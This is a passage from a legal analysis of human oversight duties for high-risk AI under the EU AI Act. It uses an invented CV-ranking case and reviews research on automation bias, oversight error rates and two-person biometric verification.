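None of this amounts to the outcome reading. A risk is a probability, so one wrongful rejection does not show that the estimate was wrong. The paragraph also requires that the risk be "judged" acceptable. It does not specify whose judgement counts, but presumably the provider must judge first, and an authority can then challenge that judgement. If the paragraph had required that the risk *be* acceptable, a provider whose honest and careful estimate turned out wrong would have been in breach. As it stands, the provider seems to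 need a defensible judgement that it revises when new evidence arrives. It cannot declare any level of risk acceptable, because the measures still have to justify the judgement. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* similarly links the treatment of residual risk to proportionality, with stricter controls where the risk is more severe.

Article 9(3) further limits the test to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or adequate technical information. An employer's decision to understaff its recruitment team is largely outside the provider's control. However, the provider must give "due consideration" to the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of its customers, and to the context in which they will presumably use the system. So if it knows that most of its customers employ hurried recruiters, it cannot base its estimate on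 ideal ones.

Article 9 therefore requires both a continuing effort and a result, which is an acceptable expected level of risk. This is a kind of outcome test, but the provider applies it to forecasts for the system as a whole. It does not guarantee anything to an individual applicant.

### What comes with the program: accuracy, instructions and logs

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. This is a duty of result, but it covers the system's own performance, not the decisions that recruiters reach with its help. It matters for oversight because the error rate determines how many errors are left for recruiters to find, and they can hardly plan their checks without knowing it.

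Article 13 is meant to tell her. It requires the system to be transparent enough to enable deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, which is a capacity. It also requires instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear", which is a result. A provider that states the wrong accuracy figure has not met this duty, however carefully it prepared the document. The list on the European Commission's *Article 13* page includes:

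- the accuracy that deployers can expect, and known circumstances that may affect it
- circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may lead to risks
- when appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people
- the human oversight measures under Article 14
- where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

The list does not include how long a review should take. But if the provider's evidence that recruiters can oversee the program comes from a trial in which they had five minutes per application, the oversight measure is known to work only at about that pace. Instructions that leave this out are hardly complete.

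Article 12 requires a capacity, since the system must "technically allow for" automatic logs. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying risks and to monitoring by the provider and the deployer. As the European Commission's *Article 12* page shows, the article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. Those contents include the identity of the people who verified a match. A CV-ranking program can therefore have a lawful log that does not show who confirmed a rejection or how long they had the application open.

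### What the employer has to add

Once the provider has supplied a system that people can oversee, the employer, as the deployer, has to assign someone able to do so. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This is best seen as a duty of result, which the employer meets only if the overseer actually has these things. An employer that sends a recruiter on a course she cannot follow has made an effort but has not met the duty, because she still lacks the necessary competence. If she has everything she needs and misses an error anyway, the employer has not breached this duty.

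Other paragraphs of Article 26 are less strict or require specific acts. The employer must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure that it uses the system according to the instructions. This is closer to an obligation of means, so an employer that trains its recruiters and runs spot checks is not necessarily in breach if one of them ignores the instructions one afternoon. The employer must also keep any logs it controls for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them.

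The employer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the program according to the instructions may create a risk that would allow authorities to intervene, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use. It must report a "serious incident" immediately, first to the provider. The Act defines this to include a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so a program that marks down applicants for career gaps could cause a serious incident if the effect on women amounts to unlawful discrimination.

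The duty to suspend refers to risks that arise when the employer follows the instructions. If a risk arises because the employer ignores the instructions, the employer must still follow them, but the text does not expressly require suspension.

The employer also takes on the provider's duties under Article 25 if it substantially modifies a high-risk system. Substantial modification includes unplanned changes that affect compliance with the high-risk requirements. An employer that disabled the override function to speed up its recruiters would probably meet that definition and become responsible under Article 14 itself. Halving the recruiters' time per application would not have this effect, because it changes their working conditions and not the system.

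#### AI literacy after the Omnibus

Article 4 covers staff and others who operate or use AI systems on behalf of a provider or deployer, a much wider group than overseers. The Omnibus reduced the duty to one of taking supportive measures and added that it does not require anyone "to guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual", as quoted by 9am.works, a website with guidance for freelancers. The EU legislature rarely says so plainly that a duty is one of effort.

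An employer should not be able to use that sentence to lower the standard for overseers, because it begins with "This obligation" and so covers only Article 4. An employer that took suitable measures does not break the law if an employee who uses a chatbot to draft job adverts remains fairly ignorant about AI, but the recruiter who oversees the ranking program must have the competence she needs. The absence of a similar disclaimer in Articles 14 and 26 is only weak evidence that they guarantee more, because they were drafted two years earlier.

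#### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. It covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page mentions education, healthcare, social services and housing among these public services. A city council that bought the recruitment program would need an assessment, but an ordinary private employer would not.

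The council would have to describe who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how it will implement human oversight according to the instructions, and what it will do if the risks materialise. It would then have to notify the authority of the results and update the assessment when circumstances change. As set out on the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the article requires the council to carry out the assessment, but does not require the risks to be low or the outcome to be safe. The assessment can still be useful as evidence, since a council that described four reviewers but employed one would find the difference hard to explain.

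The AI Office, part of the Commission, has to provide a template questionnaire, and the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on a draft. Member states may be able to ask for more. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, whereas the provider's duties are fully harmonised. If that is right, a national legislature could require councils to examine their oversight arrangements more closely, but could not add to providers' obligations under Article 14.

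### What happens after the rejections go out

Once customers use the AI system, its actual results begin to affect the provider's duties. Article 72 requires the provider to run a post-market monitoring system so that, in the words of appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*, the AI system "continues to comply" with the Act. The provider must collect and review experience from use to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. This is mainly a duty of effort, and fulfilling it depends heavily on what deployers report.

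Its findings feed back into Article 9, which requires the provider to evaluate new risks that the data reveal. Suppose the provider estimated that recruiters would catch 30 of the 40 errors, but reports from customers suggest that they catch about four. The provider can no longer rely on its estimate, and doing nothing is likely to be a breach, although the poor result does not by itself prove that the original estimate was careless.

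Article 86 gives the rejected applicant herself a right to an explanation if the employer's decision relied on the program's output and significantly affected her in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and must cover the program's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This is a duty of result, because an incomprehensible letter does not satisfy it, however hard the employer worked on it. Article 86 does not entitle her to a new decision or to have a person review the original one.

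The article may have limited practical effect. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, published a contribution arguing that it remains overshadowed by the equivalent right in data protection law. The article's focus on the program's role could still help to expose poor oversight. If recruiters had no realistic opportunity to question the ranking, no one could honestly explain the decision without admitting that the ranking more or less determined it.

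### An invented case: 300 applications in eight hours

Suppose the provider tests the program with recruiters who have five minutes for each application. The recruiters catch most of the planted errors, and the instructions for use are based on the same five minutes. An employer then assigns one trained recruiter to review 300 applications in an eight-hour day. She has 96 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. At five minutes each, the work would take 25 hours.

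The employer is the most likely to be in breach. It must take appropriate measures to ensure that it follows the instructions, but it chose a workload that makes following them impossible, so it cannot claim that it tried and failed. Its best defence is that the five minutes in the instructions is only an *assumption*, which describes how the provider ran its trial and is not a requirement for customers. A provider that wants the figure to bind its customers would do well to make it a condition of use.

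The employer could also cite Article 26(3), which preserves its freedom to organise its own resources "for the purpose of implementing" the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. That freedom lets the employer choose between four recruiters for one day and one recruiter for four days, but it much less clearly covers cutting review time by two-thirds.

The same workload may breach the separate duty to give overseers the necessary support. The Act does not define support, and an employer could argue that it means technical help or a manager to consult. Time seems at least as necessary, because a recruiter cannot use her competence or her authority to overrule the ranking if she must move on before reading the CV. The employer could respond with its own trial showing that its recruiters catch as many errors in 96 seconds as in five minutes. That would be a good defence on support,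 but a weaker one if the instructions required five minutes.

The provider has probably complied if it stated the assumption clearly. That would change if it promised in its sales brochure that one recruiter could clear 300 applications a day. The Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by its promotional and sales materials, so the provider would have presented 96 seconds per application as a normal condition of use. A trial that allowed five minutes per application would then not be evidence that people can oversee the program as sold.

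Even without such a brochure, the provider has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and it is easy to foresee that busy employers will cut review times. The provider might have the program warn recruiters who confirm rejections much faster than the tested pace. The Act does not clearly require this warning, but the case for it would be much stronger if monitoring showed that many customers confirm rejections that quickly.

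The recruiter is not in breach of any of these articles, because they place duties on the provider and the deployer. She may, however, be in breach of her employment contract.

| Possible breach | Evidence an authority could use | Evidence in defence |
|---|---|---|
| Employer did not follow the instructions | Instructions, staff rota, daily targets, times in the log | Wording that presents five minutes only as a trial condition |
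| Employer did not give the necessary support | The recruiter's account, complaints about workload, planted errors she missed at that pace | The employer's own trial at 96 seconds |
| Provider gave incomplete instructions | No mention of review time, although the trial depended on it | A clear statement of the time needed |
| Provider did not make effective oversight possible | Sales promises, customer reports, no trial under realistic conditions | Trial results, with a pass mark set in advance |

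None of these breaches depends on whether a qualified applicant was denied an interview. Even if all 300 decisions were correct, the employer would still have ignored the instructions.

#### What the log can prove

An authority would probably ask for the logs first. They might show 300 rankings and 300 confirmed rejections, all timestamped, and could well satisfy Article 12. But Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that such logs cannot establish that anyone was able to intervene.

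Janssen argues that a record can support a yes-or-no finding about particular events only if it identifies the events in legal terms and contains the relation between them on which the answer depends. Whether a human could intervene depends on whether someone had the authority and enough time to do so when the decision was made. A bare log records only that an action took place, when it took place and whether the system permitted it. Two cases with identical logs could therefore have different answers if one recruiter was free to overrule the ranking and the other needed a manager's signature.

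Janssen presents this as a necessary condition but not a sufficient one, since a detailed record can still be false or incomplete. Janssen focuses on AI agents, does not argue that Article 12 requires richer records, and proves the point by constructing cases. The report also sets out an experiment in which three groups of experts would try to answer the same questions from different kinds of records, but there are no results yet.

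The argument seems sound for a log on its own, but an authority can also compare the log with the instructions and the rota, and interview the recruiter. In the invented case, even the log alone would be strong evidence against the employer, because confirmations every 96 seconds are hard to reconcile with a five-minute review.

A log is much weaker as evidence in the employer's favour. Confirmations five minutes apart would not prove that the recruiter had opened the application, understood the score or had permission to change it. To show that, the employer would need records of when she opened each file, what authority she had at the time, and when the rejection became final. Article 12 does not expressly require these records for a CV-ranking program, but an employer that expects to have to prove compliance with Article 26 would be wise to keep them.

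## The automation bias clause: is awareness enough?

A recruiter who confirms a rejection every 96 seconds may believe that she is judging each applicant when she is mostly agreeing with the program. Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act addresses this problem by requiring providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely on the output automatically or too heavily. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) sets the clause's full text beside a list of compliance questions. The full text adds that this awareness matters in particular for systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, as a CV-ranking program does.

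Awareness is a modest goal, because an overseer can know that people over-rely on machines and still over-rely on the one she is using. A provider could therefore try to comply by issuing a warning, while an applicant would care only about whether the warning changed anything.

### A duty for the provider, causes at the deployer

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, the automation bias clause is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is also the only cognitive bias the Act names, although overseers may make the opposite mistake and distrust a system that is more accurate than they are, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. The clause dates from the Commission's 2021 draft, and the legislative history hardly explains it. Parliament had warned, citing experiments, that people may trust AI more than their own judgement, but the final recitals do not include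 this warning. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the wording may be mild because the science on the bias's causes and remedies is still unsettled.

Their main criticism is that the clause binds the provider, while the bias arises in the deployer's workplace. The employer sets the workload and decides whether to hold recruiters accountable for their decisions, so it can buy a well-designed program and still cause the bias by setting a daily target.

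Laux and Ruschemeier propose to narrow this gap by reading Article 26 in light of Article 14. They argue that if overseers need the "necessary competence, training, and authority", the employer must also enable them to be aware of automation bias, as far as it controls the causes. This is plausible, since a recruiter who has never heard that people tend to approve rankings without scrutiny arguably lacks some of the competence she needs. It is harder to derive a duty to lighten workloads from a duty to enable awareness, because a lighter workload may reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it. The employer's separate duty to support its overseers is a better basis for requiring lighter workloads.

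Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the clause as a duty to notify and add a paragraph about automation bias to the manual. They reject this reading because they take effectiveness to be the legal test under Article 14. For more substantial measures, they look to efforts against racial and gender bias in American courts. These measures include reminders of fallibility in the work interface, a slower pace, simpler tasks, and a record of decisions that can reveal patterns. The compliance questions for recruitment software also go beyond notification. One is whether recruiters can adjust rankings outside a few predefined exceptional cases.

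A provider could also overcorrect for automation bias. If it fears a fine for automation bias but not for the opposite error, it has a reason to make overseers suspicious of everything, for instance by casting doubt on every output. This would harm the employer and the wrongly treated applicants. Laux and Ruschemeier think the law's focus on one bias could reflect a choice to tolerate human error as long as machines do not take over decisions. That policy would be coherent, but it fits poorly with Article 14(2)'s aim of reducing risk.

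The clause also does not apply to systems exempt from the high-risk class under Article 6(3), such as some tools that flag departures from past decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier object that reviewers may defer to such a tool whatever its maker intended. They propose that providers check their safeguards against Article 14(4)(b) before claiming the exemption.

### Proving that bias influenced a decision

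Awareness is an internal state, and courts regularly assess internal states, such as intent in criminal cases. Automation bias is harder to prove because it usually shows only in a pattern of decisions. A recruiter who confirms the rejection of a qualified applicant may have deferred to the program, but she may also have misread the CV or applied a standard of her own that happened to agree with the ranking. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a single decision will rarely be enough to show bias.

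Researchers get around this by finding out what people decide without the machine. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants first made an identification, and some then received AI advice that contradicted it. The study counted a switch to wrong advice as automation bias, and found a rate of 9.0% in a sample of the American public and 3.9% among cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a randomised crossover study in which 40 clinicians looked for ruptured knee ligaments on MRI scans with and without AI, so their unaided readings provided a comparison. That study attributed 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance to automation bias.

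An employer's log normally doesn't show how a recruiter rated candidates before she saw the program's ranking. A provider could record this by having her enter her own rating first. An authority could then see how often she changed her mind, and in which direction. The Act does not require this step, and it would use up some of the time that employers buy the software to save.

Laux and Ruschemeier think re-enacting the oversight process as an experiment after a complaint would probably cost too much, and nobody has yet developed a standard test. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who would review what overseers learned about automation bias and check the timestamps of their decisions for signs of inattention. Such evidence shows that the conditions were likely to produce the bias, but it is much less useful for establishing whether a particular applicant lost her interview because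 of it. It therefore suits the capacity reading, which focuses on those conditions.

#### Three women and four men

Calling a decision biased also presupposes that somebody knows the right one. Laux and Ruschemeier illustrate this difficulty with an example from Langer, Baum and Schlicker. The provider of a hiring system states that the selection rate of minority groups should be at least 80% of the rate of the most successful group. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men for interview. The women's selection rate is 30% and the men's is 40%, so the women's rate is only 75% of the men's, which signals unfairness by the provider's own measure.

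The overseer may nevertheless look at the applications, judge the process fair and approve the list. An outside observer could not distinguish this from deference to the program. It could easily be sound judgement, because with so few applicants, inviting one more woman would raise the ratio from 0.75 to 1.00.

The provider's threshold does not legally bind her either. She has to consider EU non-discrimination law, where courts have so far relied more on context and their own intuition than on statistics. The provider, the employer and a court may therefore each have a different idea of the correct outcome. When AI is used in court proceedings, there is no independent answer, because only another legal procedure can assess the result of the first. Proof is much easier when the program has simply misread a date.

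### Do overseers catch bad outputs?

The best-known critique of oversight rules is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are unable to perform the oversight the policies require, and that the policies therefore legitimize flawed algorithms. Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

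Some of that pessimism came from Green's own experiments. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Green and Yiling Chen in which participants judged pretrial case files with or without an algorithmic risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) cites Green's work for the finding that oversight often becomes procedural rather than substantive.

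#### The Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, has since run an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each chose twelve times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had performed well.

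The researchers assigned 460 professionals to decide alone. Another 474 saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Participants who saw grades followed the two systems equally often, but neither very closely. When one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

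That was still enough to change who got the job or loan. The professionals favoured women over men when they decided alone. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

Gaudeul and colleagues interpret their results as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, because the professionals often overrode the AI to suit their own preferences. Most of them would have earned more by following either system throughout. So over-reliance, the danger named in Article 14(4)(b), was not the main problem here, and warning the professionals against it might have made the fair AI less useful.

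The experiment also bears on whether a notice is enough. The researchers had told participants that the generic AI took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but it still influenced them. They may have followed it deliberately, since they were paid for picking good performers. In later interviews, professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A notice does little to deter overseers who understand the risk and have a reason to accept it. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarised the study for policymakers, called for clear guidelines on when to override the AI and for giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

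#### Experts do better, but not always

A hiring experiment at the University of Washington shows deference less ambiguously. Participants picked three of five candidates for interview, first without AI and then with simulated AI suggestions that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants' choices mirrored the bias in the suggestions.

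The research is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Many of the nine paid online workers to judge things they had no stake in, such as whether a stranger would reoffend. Green's conclusion may therefore be too broad to apply to a trained recruiter. Oversight has also worked in practice. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions British child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice.

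Expertise does not reliably protect against automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, a task close to their normal work, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

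How well people catch an AI's errors depends as much on the kind of error as on the person checking. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online participants checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company emissions reports. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. A provider that tests human oversight of its recruitment program by planting typing errors would overestimate how well people catch the program's real errors. The planted errors have to resemble those the program actually makes, such as undervaluing an unusual career.

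The experiments share a weakness, because their systems are wrong so often that they would hardly reach the market. Beck and colleagues measured performance on seven tables, four of which contained an error, and in the mammogram study 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. People might well find errors harder to spot when they are rare. Beck and colleagues also found that participants who were sceptical of AI were more accurate overall, although they rejected more correct figures. That advantage shrinks as errors become rarer, and it might disappear if only one figure in twenty were wrong.

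### Does training or better design help?

Results so far suggest that training, the obvious remedy, does not eliminate automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors who received unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those whose suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

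The trial had no untrained group, so it does not show that the course was useless. The gap is also probably larger than the effect of the bias alone, because doctors given bad suggestions were misled and also lost the help of good ones. But these doctors still showed the bias after 20 hours of training, which is far more than most employers will give a recruiter. The low rate among West Point cadets is more encouraging, although cadets differ from the general public in many ways besides their training.

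Experience with the system may not help much either. The Parliament Magazine piece reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

Design changes have had more promising results. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with 72 AI-trained doctors, again with errors in three of six cases. One group saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic light for each case showing how accurate three other language models judged the suggestion to be. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9) than the doctors who saw only the suggestions. The traffic light pointed doctors to the suggestions that were probably wrong, which a general reminder that AI can be wrong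 does not do.

The way a system presents its answer also makes a difference. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some saw a single diagnosis from GPT-4, some saw a list of five possible diagnoses, and some saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. A control group had no AI. When both the top diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed it 80% of the time with the list, but only about 30% of the time with the other two formats. Step-by-step reasoning raised their accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over the control group. (It was wrong in only four of the 20 cases, so the figure of 30% rests on few errors.)

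These results do not establish a reliable way to prevent over-reliance. The compliance questions for recruitment software list showing a set of alternative outputs as an example of a measure against it, but radiologists were most easily misled when they saw such a set. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people a model's top two answers helped when the model was right and brought no meaningful gain when it was wrong. Letting people answer smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answer avoided this pattern. Explanations can also increase over-reliance. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations, whether these were right or wrong.

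Some design mistakes are easier to identify. In half of the emissions experiment, participants who marked a figure as wrong also had to supply the right one, and they made fewer corrections. A program that lets a recruiter confirm a rejection with one click but requires a written justification for an override creates a similar incentive to accept the program's output. Unlike the recruiter's workload, this design choice is entirely up to the provider.

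The evidence weakens the argument that a bare notice satisfies Article 14(4)(b). The measures with the best results go well beyond general awareness and give overseers information about the specific decision they are reviewing. Read alone, the clause does not clearly require such measures. But it exists to implement paragraph 1, and a provider whose trials show that recruiters ignore a warning has not made effective oversight possible by printing it. For a low-stakes system, a clear warning may still be sufficient on grounds of proportionality. It is also uncertain which measures reduce over-reliance, and a careful provider can choose a well-supported one and find that it fails with its own users. This is a reason not to treat every later instance of over-reliance as a breach.

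### When 50 errors become 58

Overseers can miss errors through automation bias, but they can also introduce errors by reversing correct recommendations. Suppose the recruitment program makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. The recruiter corrects 30 of the 50, which is better than participants in several of these experiments managed. She also reverses 38 of the 950 correct recommendations, or 4%. The final decisions contain 58 errors, the 20 she missed and the 38 she introduced, compared with 50 if she had not intervened.

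Let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs she corrects, and *r* the share of correct outputs she reverses. Oversight reduces the number of errors only if

*p* × *c* > (1 − *p*) × *r*

Here the left side is 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.030 and the right side is 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.038. Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so she adds more errors by reversing 4% of the correct outputs than she removes by catching 60% of the wrong ones. To reduce errors overall, she would have to wrongly reverse fewer than 30 outputs per 1,000.

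On the outcome reading, this oversight fails if the measure is the number of errors. On the capacity reading it might pass, because she understood the outputs, felt free to disagree and used the override 68 times, so a checklist would find nothing wrong. She would even look fairly good in a trial that recorded only how many planted errors she caught. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* sensibly concludes that testers must measure both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone. A provider's trial should do the same, because people cannot "effectively" oversee a system, as Article 14(1) requires, if its typical overseer cannot tell good outputs from bad ones, however easy the system is to override.

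Awareness also has limits. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer looks for cues that something is wrong. Theories of signal detection distinguish how well people can tell when something is wrong from how readily they raise the alarm. A warning about automation bias may only make the recruiter more willing to intervene, so that she catches 35 errors instead of 30 but reverses 60 correct outputs instead of 38. To catch more errors and reverse fewer correct outputs, she needs better cues, such as the passage of the CV that the program could not interpret, and enough time to read it.

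She did not necessarily make things worse in the sense of Article 14(2), which is about risks rather than errors. Suppose all 50 wrong outputs reject qualified applicants, and all 38 wrongful reversals give an unqualified applicant an interview. If a wrongful rejection is twice as serious as a wasted interview, the program alone causes 100 units of harm, while the program and recruiter together cause 78. Her oversight is worthwhile if a wrongful rejection counts for at least about 1.3 times as much as a wasted interview. If her reversals instead exclude qualified people, perhaps because she prefers applicants like herself, no such weighting makes her oversight worthwhile. The employer is best placed to find out which is happening, by reviewing overrides as well as confirmations.

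### Overseers who are less accurate than the system

The same recruiter can be useful with one system and harmful with another. If she always corrects 60% of wrong outputs and reverses 4% of correct ones, the results per 1,000 outputs are as follows:

| Errors by the system alone | Errors she misses | Errors she adds | Errors with oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 32 | 112 |
| 50 | 20 | 38 | 58 |
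| 10 | 4 | about 40 | about 44 |

So as systems improve, oversight that used to help can start to do harm. Medicine may already be in this position. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, the model alone also outperformed every group of radiologists. Sterz and colleagues note the irony that people end up overseeing systems meant to overcome their own imperfections.

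These comparisons, however, measure how well physicians solve cases themselves, with or without a model's help, not how well they oversee a system. An overseer only has to recognise some of the system's mistakes without overriding its correct answers, which depends on whether she has information the system lacks. A doctor who would have missed a rare disease can still notice that the system has confused two patients' files.

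Overseers do not automatically approach the job this way. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which participants oversaw an AI that graded tests. Most began by grading every test themselves and comparing the results. They had better experiences when they looked for the AI's particular weaknesses or concentrated on borderline cases. If the AI is the better grader, regrading every test is likely to add errors.

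Rare failures provide a stronger argument for keeping an overseer. Suppose a faulty update makes the recruitment program wrong in 600 of 1,000 cases for a week. At her usual rates, the recruiter corrects 360 of these errors and adds 16, which leaves 256. She has prevented 344 errors, enough to offset 43 ordinary weeks at eight extra errors each. If she notices the pattern and stops the program, she prevents more. You can learn little about such weeks from average accuracy figures. The argument depends on her staying alert through months when the program is nearly always right, which is when automation bias is most likely to set in.

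Oversight may also serve purposes that error counts don't measure. Corrêa and colleagues connect it with fairness, which for them includes accountability, empathy and equal treatment. A rejected applicant may reasonably want a person to answer for the decision, even if the program would have been right slightly more often. This is a good reason to have overseers, but it has limits. Article 14(2) covers risks to fundamental rights, so it is not only about accuracy, but it does not state that a human decision is valuable in itself. An overseer who cannot tell when the program is wrong also provides little accountability.

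An employer with a very accurate program could therefore ask recruiters to overrule it only when they can point to something it missed or a right it ignored. This should reduce wrongful reversals more than useful ones, and it is compatible with the Act as long as recruiters remain free to override "in any particular situation". They would not be free in practice if each override counted against their daily targets. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes overseers' authority conditional on their being able to override without harming their careers.

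## Rules that prescribe a particular human act

Paragraphs 1 to 4 of Article 14 mostly let overseers decide whether to step in. A recruiter who can override the ranking program but never does might not be breaking any rule in the Act. Other provisions require a person to take a particular step, such as confirming a match or making the final decision.

### Two people for every biometric match

Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, usually by comparing faces on camera with a database. If a football stadium scans faces at its gates to find banned fans, it may not turn away a fan the system has matched until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" the match. Recital 73, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls this an "enhanced human oversight requirement".

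The text on the European Commission's Article 14 page places the requirement on the provider, whose oversight measures must "ensure" that the deployer takes no action on an unconfirmed match. This goes further than paragraph 4, which requires the provider only to enable people to do things. The obvious method is a technical lock that hides the match from the stewards until two reviewers have confirmed it. The provider could instead write the two checks into the instructions for use, which the stadium must take appropriate measures to follow. But a busy gate team can ignore an instruction, so the wording favours a lock wherever one is feasible.

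The rule applies only when the deployer wants to act on a match made by the system. If the system fails to recognise a banned fan, nobody has to check anything. If the two reviewers disagree, the stadium cannot act on the match. If both confirm a wrong match, the stadium has still met the two-person requirement, and the misidentified fan has to seek a remedy outside this rule.

Recital 73 keeps the burden fairly light. One of the two people may be the system's operator, and it may be enough for the system to log both verifications automatically.

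### Police, borders and Article 26(10)

The two-person requirement does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The rest of Article 14 still applies, so a border force needs a system that its officers can effectively oversee. But the exception could remove much of the requirement's practical value. Police and border agencies are probably among the main users of remote biometric identification, and they can do more damage with a wrong match than a stadium can.

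Article 26(10) sets a separate limit for searches of recorded material after the event, which the Act calls "post-remote" identification. According to the European Commission's Article 26 page, police who use such a system for a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person need authorisation, in advance or within 48 hours, from a court or an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review. They do not need authorisation to identify a potential suspect for the first time from objective facts directly linked to the offence. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it.

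Law enforcement authorities also may not take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely on the output" of such a system. This rule is narrower than Article 14(5), which covers any action, including a steward's decision to take a fan aside. It is also vaguer, because it does not specify what the police must add to the output. It might be enough for a second officer to look at the match, or the police might need other evidence, such as phone records that place the suspect nearby. I think the second is the better reading of "solely", but the Act does not settle the question, and the same word has long been disputed in data protection law.

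An officer who only looks at the same match adds a signature to the decision but no new ground for it.

### When two checks are worth one

Suppose the stadium's system reports 100 false matches in a season, and each of two reviewers, Anna and Ben, misses 30% of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, Ben repeats 30% of Anna's, and nine false matches get past both (0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09). If Ben instead clicks "confirm" whenever he sees that Anna has, he repeats all her mistakes, and 30 false matches get through, as many as if Anna had worked alone.

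The share of false matches that gets past both reviewers is

*m* × *k*

where *m* is the share that Anna misses and *k* is the share of her mistakes that Ben repeats. The word "separately" in Article 14(5) is an attempt to keep *k* low. If Ben copies Anna, the stadium is presumably in breach, because he has not verified anything himself. But the log shows two confirmations either way.

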